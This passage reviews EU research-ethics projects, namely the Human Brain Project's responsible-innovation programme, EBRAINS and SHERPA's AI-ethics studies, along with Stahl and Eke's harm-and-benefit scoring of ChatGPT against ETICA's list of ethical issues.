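Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues justified this approach more fully in *Beyond Research Ethics* (2019). Like ETICA, they argued that ethics review suits medical trials better than computing. They added that a committee can judge only what its members know about, and that reviewers tend to examine how researchers work but assume the results will be good.

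Their alternative drew on discourse ethics, a theory associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion. No real discussion meets this standard, but people can use it to see what to improve, such as who takes part and whether they can speak freely.

The HBP added dialogue to ethics review rather than replacing the review, although the article calls dialogue "the only way forward". Laboratories still needed local approvals, and the Commission's reviewers examined the project's ethics up to two or three times a year. But people used the procedures differently. An answer on a compliance questionnaire often led to a longer conversation, in which scientists asked questions and Ethics Support asked for clarification. This is close to what ETICA's governance team had proposed.

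Stahl and colleagues also described the drawbacks of dialogue. It takes money and time away from science, and some researchers resented this. A junior researcher cannot speak as freely as a professor or a Commission official, and well-organised groups could use an open debate to steer research for political or religious reasons. Stahl and colleagues credited the dialogues with contributing to the privacy-sensitive design of the HBP's medical data systems and the appointment of a data protection officer, but acknowledged that nobody can know how the project would have developed without the dialogues. New EU data protection law took effect in 2018 and would probably have forced some of these changes anyway.

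### What the team learned

By 2021 the team had concluded that compliance tended to dominate RRI. Stahl and colleagues found that scientists and managers readily understood why they had to obey data protection law or obtain approval for animal experiments, but were much harder to interest in questions without a legal deadline, such as what it would mean to create artificial consciousness. Interviewees in Horizon 2020's security line also talked about data protection when NewHoRRIzon's researchers asked them about ethics, which suggests that the problem was not peculiar to the HBP.

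The HBP's handling of dual use shows that a project can go beyond legal compliance. The legal question concerned export controls, which hardly affected the HBP's basic research, so a purely legal check would have stopped at that question. The ethics team also discussed wider uses of brain research. After it published its Opinion, the HBP's governing bodies set up the working group to act on it. Some scientists, however, questioned whether the team had a mandate to make recommendations and whether the Opinions should be public.

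Team members disagreed about what RRI was and struggled to demonstrate success. They could count papers, workshops and ethics approvals, but could not tell from these numbers whether the culture of research had changed. Scientists complained that the RRI programme, which had given them questionnaires, registries and action plans, ignored problems they considered ethical, including excessive bureaucracy.

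Stahl later reconsidered another early decision, which was not to begin with a list of the ethical issues the HBP was likely to raise. In his essay for Bitsch's anthology, he recalls that some colleagues had wanted such a list, which the team nicknamed the "laundry list", but opponents objected that it could be endless, and they won. The Commission's ethics reviewers kept asking what the issues were, so the team drew an ethics map. Some seven years later, Stahl found that every category on an early version of the map was still relevant, although the team had not been thinking about the ethics of AI at the start. He concluded that ethical issues change slowly and that he would now argue more strongly for a list based on earlier research.

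This amounts to a belated defence of ETICA's method, although the essay does not name the project. ETICA had published such a list in 2011, and it included AI. The HBP might have taken up AI sooner if it had started from that list.

### Responsibility by design and EBRAINS

The HBP's main legacy is EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure that gives scientists access to brain data, models and computing tools. The ethics team had to decide how RRI could continue there without the HBP's funding. Stahl and colleagues proposed "responsibility by design", building responsible practices into a project's results so that the practices continue after the project ends. Others had already used similar terms, including consultants who evaluated early RRI policy in 2012.

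In the HBP's final phase, the team moved specialists in data governance and community building into the groups developing EBRAINS. It also trained future users and planned a method for assessing commercial applications. Its wider aim was to make responsibility part of the decision to launch a project, since funders usually add RRI after making the main choices. EBRAINS was a poor test of that aim because the decision to build it had already been made. The authors also conceded that most effects would appear only after the people paid to study them had left.

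Most of this evidence comes from people who worked on the programme, and outside assessments are more reserved. In Bitsch's anthology, von Schomberg credits the HBP with contributing to responsible brain research but thinks its effect on responsible innovation has still to be addressed. He calls for assessing the quality of the knowledge it produced and steering its applications towards socially desirable goals. In the same volume, three former members of the HBP's ethics advisory bodies, independent experts but not complete outsiders, recall that their mandate was unclear.

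In 2014, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter to the Commission criticising the HBP's narrow scientific focus and its management. After mediation, the HBP changed its governance and direction. RRI is supposed to make research responsive to such concerns, but here the decisive pressure came from other neuroscientists and the funder.

Some of the programme has survived. A task force wrote an Ethics and Society Vision for EBRAINS and helped create a permanent Ethics and Society Committee. The team also left online training materials and a framework for data governance. EBRAINS received a further €38 million from the EU for 2024 to 2026, but its long-term plan relies on core funding from member states. Stahl and colleagues expected that data protection and other legal requirements would be easier to maintain under that arrangement than foresight or public engagement.

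## The SHERPA project and Stahl's later work on AI ethics

SHERPA was a Horizon 2020 project on how "smart information systems", which combine AI with big data analytics, affect ethics and human rights. Stahl coordinated the project, which started in 2018. According to CORDIS, its eleven partners came from six European countries and represented universities, industry, civil society, standards bodies, ethics committees and the arts. While ETICA had covered eleven technologies, many still in laboratories, SHERPA covered a single group that organisations were already using. Its researchers could therefore consult people who worked with these technologies.

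### Criticism of ETICA's method

ETICA had used published texts to identify both emerging technologies and their ethical issues. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, found neither this method nor its two alternatives fully satisfactory. Brey noted that ETICA's researchers would ideally have carried out their own futures studies but lacked the resources. Instead, they combined many existing studies, assuming that this would reduce the effect of each study's biases. That assumption holds only if the studies are biased in different directions. The documents ETICA used came largely from governments and research institutions, both of which have reasons to present new technology as promising.

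Brey also objected to the scenario method, in which researchers imagine how a future moral debate will unfold. This method predicts what people will argue about, which may differ from what matters morally. The public can miss a serious problem because the technology is too opaque. The objection partly applies to ETICA too, because its list of issues depended on what computer ethicists had chosen to write about. Ethicists are more likely than the public to spot a hidden problem, but they also favour certain topics.

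Brey later joined SHERPA through the University of Twente and was a lead author of its guidelines.

### Case studies, scenarios and interviews

SHERPA's researchers began with ten case studies of organisations that used AI, in fields such as insurance, agriculture, government and employee monitoring. They tried to interview a technical expert and a manager in each organisation. *Artificial intelligence for human flourishing* (Stahl, Andreou and colleagues, 2020) reports a total of 22 interviewees, while *Ethical Issues of AI* (Stahl, 2021) reports 42.

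The team sorted what it heard into 26 ethical issues. Privacy came up in all ten cases, and security and transparency in nine each. Only the agriculture case raised the loss of human contact. But the same word often referred to different problems. Privacy in medical diagnosis has little in common with privacy on a farm that uses data to improve its yields, and each needs its own safeguards. This supports the ETICA governance team's argument that people understand ethical issues from within their own circumstances.

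Stahl and colleagues also found that the issues in these organisations largely matched those in the academic literature. This gives ETICA some support, since it suggests that researchers can find most of the issues by reading the literature and that interviews mainly add context. But the researchers labelled the interview material with widely accepted terms, which makes a match more likely.

The partners also wrote five scenarios, on social care, information warfare, education, transport and predictive policing, and revised each one with stakeholders at a workshop. The scenarios were set less than five years ahead because policy makers have to think in election cycles. Scenarios with a horizon so much shorter than ETICA's are more believable and easier to act on, but they lose much of the early warning that ETICA was meant to provide.

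SHERPA then ran a large online survey and 35 stakeholder interviews. According to *Report of Interview Analysis* (Iordanou, Christodoulou and Antoniou, 2020), 14 of the interviews tested SHERPA's own proposals and 21 explored the issues more openly. Eleven main issues came up in the open interviews. Most were familiar, but some concerned working life and business practice, such as the mistreatment of employees and the unethical sale of data.

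### The Delphi study

SHERPA used a Delphi study, a survey of experts in several rounds, to decide which issues and remedies to prioritize. *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) describes the three rounds. Preparation began in July 2019, and the study ended in October 2020. The team invited 231 experts, half of them women, and hoped that about 60 would take part.

| Round | Task | Usable responses | Highest results |
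|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (October 2019 to January 2020) | Name the three most important issues and suggest remedies | 41 | Lack of transparency (19 mentions), lack of privacy (17), bias and discrimination (17) |
| 2 (March to August 2020) | Rate 39 issues and 52 remedies from 1 to 5 | 26 | Issues: misuse of personal data (4.05), lack of privacy (3.96). Remedies: investigative journalism (4.48), exchange of best practices (4.43) |
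| 3 (September to October 2020) | Choose three of the 15 best-rated remedies for immediate action | 43 | Systematic testing of AI systems (16 choices), frameworks and toolkits (13), stakeholder dialogue (10) |

The second round was long and coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The team offered respondents a €10 voucher, which nobody claimed. Few people responded, so small differences between the scores mean little.

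A larger difference concerned regulation. Experts mentioned it more than any other remedy in the first round, but in the second, none of the 18 specific regulatory proposals reached the top 15, and 12 were in the bottom 15. The scoring method explains part of this. Each score was the average of ratings for how desirable, feasible and probable a remedy was, so a law that experts wanted but did not expect scored lower. But regulation also had the lowest average desirability, at 3.70 compared with 4.34 for technical remedies. Respondents may have liked regulation in general more than any of the specific proposals.

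Santiago and colleagues criticised the remedies that respondents favoured. Most were cheap, quick and vaguely defined, and the respondents did not agree on who should carry them out. SHERPA went on to recommend stronger EU regulation and an EU agency for AI, citing its other research. It was entitled to depart from the views of 26 respondents, but doing so makes it hard to see how much the Delphi study contributed to its recommendations. The experts' low expectations of regulation also proved wrong. They rated the probability of the regulatory proposals at 2.79 on average, but the Commission proposed the AI Act six months after the study ended.

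The panel had little interest in more distant risks. A few respondents had raised the "awakening" of AI in the first round. The panel rated it among the issues most likely to cause public debate, but lowest for the number of people affected and the effect on them. Santiago and colleagues concluded that respondents had taken "most important" to mean most relevant to Western societies now and in the near future.

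### AI as an ecosystem

Stahl divided the 39 issues from the case studies and the Delphi study into three groups. Some, such as privacy, bias and safety, arise from machine learning, which needs large amounts of data and produces results that even its developers cannot fully predict or explain. Others, such as job losses and the concentration of economic power, concern life in a digital society. The rest are metaphysical questions about reality and human nature, which people often raise in connection with artificial general intelligence.

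Better testing or data protection can reduce many of the problems of machine learning. But a single developer can do little about unemployment or the power of large technology companies, because these depend on how a whole society uses AI. Stahl therefore describes AI as a set of overlapping ecosystems, in which organisations, people, technologies and rules affect one another and nobody has overall control.

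Viewing AI as an ecosystem changes the question of responsibility. Stahl distinguishes an autonomous car's developer, which may be the manufacturer, from its deployer, perhaps a company that sells rides, and its user, the passenger. If the car injured a pedestrian, a conventional inquiry would ask which of them was at fault. An ecosystem inquiry would also ask who set the rules for testing, whether the manufacturer told the ride company enough about the car's limits, and whether competition had rewarded both companies for launching early. *The ethics of ChatGPT* (Stahl and Eke, 2023) turns the question of who is responsible into one of how to structure the ecosystem so that it promotes good effects and prevents bad ones.

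The idea is useful for harms to which many people contribute, but it can make it easy for each of them to blame the others. Santiago and colleagues had complained that the Delphi panel's favourite remedies gave everyone a role without making anyone accountable, and the same could happen here. The members of an ecosystem also have very unequal power. Stahl and Eke acknowledge this, noting that the leading technology companies are unlikely to want to change a market structure that benefits them.

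### From recommendations to the Commission's guidance

SHERPA based its nine final recommendations on the ecosystem idea. One was to use clear definitions of AI. Five concerned knowledge: a baseline model for AI impact assessments, ethics by design, education, standards and security analysis. The other three concerned governance: a regulatory framework, an independent European agency for AI, and an AI ethics officer in organisations. The agency and the ethics officer partly address the worry about accountability, because each would give a specific person or body a duty to act. The EU has since created an AI Office, but it is part of the Commission, not an independent agency.

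*Guidelines for the development and use of SIS* (Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, 2019) gave developers and users much more practical detail. It started from more than 70 existing sets of guidelines and analysed 25 closely. It took seven requirements, including transparency, accountability and human agency, from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and changed them slightly. It then attached specific tasks to the stages of work that companies already follow. For developers, it used CRISP-DM, a common six-phase model for data projects that runs from understanding the business need to deployment. A team building an emotion-recognition system, for example, should identify this as a sensitive use in the first phase, before it collects any data.

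Attaching ethics to an existing routine gives it a place in the schedule, which general principles lack. But Brey and colleagues admitted that the guidelines suited managers and ethics officers better than developers, who would need training first. They planned to produce more material in SIENNA, another Horizon 2020 project.

SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* asked the Commission to provide training and guidelines for researchers in Horizon Europe, arguing that many people working on AI had little awareness of its ethical problems. In November 2021 the Commission's research department issued such guidance, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021). It names SHERPA and SIENNA among its sources, and Stahl was one of its reviewers. It sets out six principles and turns them into requirements. For instance, developers must tell people when they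 are talking to a chatbot and must not deliberately encourage attachment or addiction to a system.

This is much firmer evidence of influence than universities' claims about Horizon 2020, because the document itself identifies its sources. Dainow and Brey wrote the document at the Commission's request, but it is not official EU guidance, and applicants to Horizon Europe do not have to follow it.

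### Applying ETICA's list to ChatGPT

Stahl returned to ETICA's list of issues after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He and Damian Eke of De Montfort University argued that the debate about the chatbot focused too narrowly on topics such as student cheating and whether software could be an author. They wanted a systematic review that also covered benefits.

Stahl and Eke used the version of ETICA's list in *Ethics of Emerging Information and Communication Technologies* (Stahl, Timmermans and Flick, 2017) and merged it with three others. *Ethics of Emerging Information and Communication Technologies* had placed the issues within the debate on responsible innovation and grouped them under six headings: conceptual issues and ethical theories, impact on individuals, consequences for society, uncertainty of outcomes, perceptions of technology, and the role of humans. The numbers in the table come from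 counting the entries in Stahl and Eke's appendices.

| Source of the list | How its makers chose the issues | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| ETICA, in the 2017 version | From analyses of emerging technologies | 15 |
| David Wright's ethical impact assessment | From the principles of biomedical ethics, with privacy and data protection added | 25 |
| Brey's anticipatory technology ethics | From the philosophical ethics of technology | 34 |
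| A 2020 European Parliament study of AI | From AI's effects on society, psychology, finance, law, the environment and trust | 19 |

ETICA thus supplied the fewest of the 93 entries, fewer than the list by Brey, a critic of ETICA. Combining the lists reduced the dependence on any one method. However, Stahl and Eke removed few duplicates. Nine entries mention privacy in some form, and autonomy appears three times.

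For each entry, they briefly described how ChatGPT might do harm and how it might do good. They rated the likelihood of each effect from 1 (low) to 3 (high), rated its severity or value on the same scale, and multiplied the two ratings. This gave every entry a harm score and a benefit score, each between 1 and 9. They then subtracted the harm score from the benefit score to get a net score.

Responsibility, which was on ETICA's original list, shows how this works. Stahl and Eke thought that ChatGPT could help people understand complicated situations and so hold others to account. They considered it much more likely that powerful organisations would use it to flood public debate with confusing text and escape responsibility. A harm that is both highly likely and severe scores 3 × 3 = 9. If the benefit were just as large but unlikely, it would score 3 × 1 = 3, and the net score would be −6.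 (The numbers in this example are only an illustration.)

Thirty entries received the maximum score for harm. Stahl and Eke grouped them under social justice and rights, individual needs, culture and identity, and the environment. Eleven received the maximum for benefit, and all four lists supplied some of them:

- ETICA: the role of humans, how people perceive technology, and collective identity and the good life
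- Wright: sustainability and beneficence (doing good)
- Brey: animal welfare, physical health, independent thinking, and support for important social institutions
- European Parliament study: the financial system and the labour market

Stahl and Eke called the group "very eclectic" and explained it by saying that such broad matters depend on good communication, which ChatGPT can improve. This reasoning is weak for animal welfare, and it would apply to almost any communication technology.

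The scores are best read as two experts' opinions. Stahl and Eke checked each other's work, published their reasoning and acknowledged that other researchers could reach different conclusions. Almost a third of the entries tie for the highest harm score, so the scale is too coarse to show which of them deserves attention first. Some entries are also duplicates, so the 30 entries cover fewer than 30 separate harms.

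Stahl and Eke tested the list against others' work, including a DeepMind report on 21 risks of language models and OpenAI's documents on GPT-4, and took the substantial overlap as confirmation. A list of 93 broad entries would overlap with almost any account of the subject, though, so the comparison shows that the list is comprehensive but not that the scores are right.

They also assessed ChatGPT at a particular time, assuming that it would be free to everyone and considering only the immediate effects of a system that converses and produces convincing text. Readers can infer little from their scores about later systems that carry out long tasks for their users. They excluded artificial general intelligence from the study but acknowledged that it might turn out to be the most significant ethical question.

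They acknowledged the wider criticism of ethical foresight by citing Floridi and Strait's 2020 review of six ethical foresight methods. Their position, which was close to ETICA's, was that no method can remove uncertainty about the future, but a systematic one lets other people see the reasoning and challenge it.

Stahl and Eke compared their scoring to risk management and impact assessment, and advised companies to consider an impact assessment before releasing a system. They cited a review of AI impact assessments that Stahl had published with Josephina Antoniou and others the same year. ETICA had asked legislators to create a framework for such assessments, whereas Stahl and Eke left it to companies to decide whether to do one.

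### Where the ethical issues are located

Like ETICA, the ChatGPT study inferred ethical issues mainly from the technology's general features. In *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT*, Stahl (2025) uses the idea of an affordance to explain where such issues are located. An affordance is a possibility for action that exists between a thing and its user. For example, most adults can climb a staircase but a person in a wheelchair cannot, so the possibility of climbing depends on both the staircase and the person.

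Stahl argues that ChatGPT's ethical issues arise from its affordances and also depend on the surrounding ecosystem. For example, its ability to write a fluent essay threatens a university that grades students on essays written at home, but matters much less to one that relies on oral examinations.

This makes the ecosystem idea easier to apply to everyday cases, because people can intervene in more than one place. The university can change its examinations without waiting for OpenAI to change ChatGPT. A single score for a technology is also of limited use, since the same feature could deserve a 9 for harm in one setting and a 1 in another.
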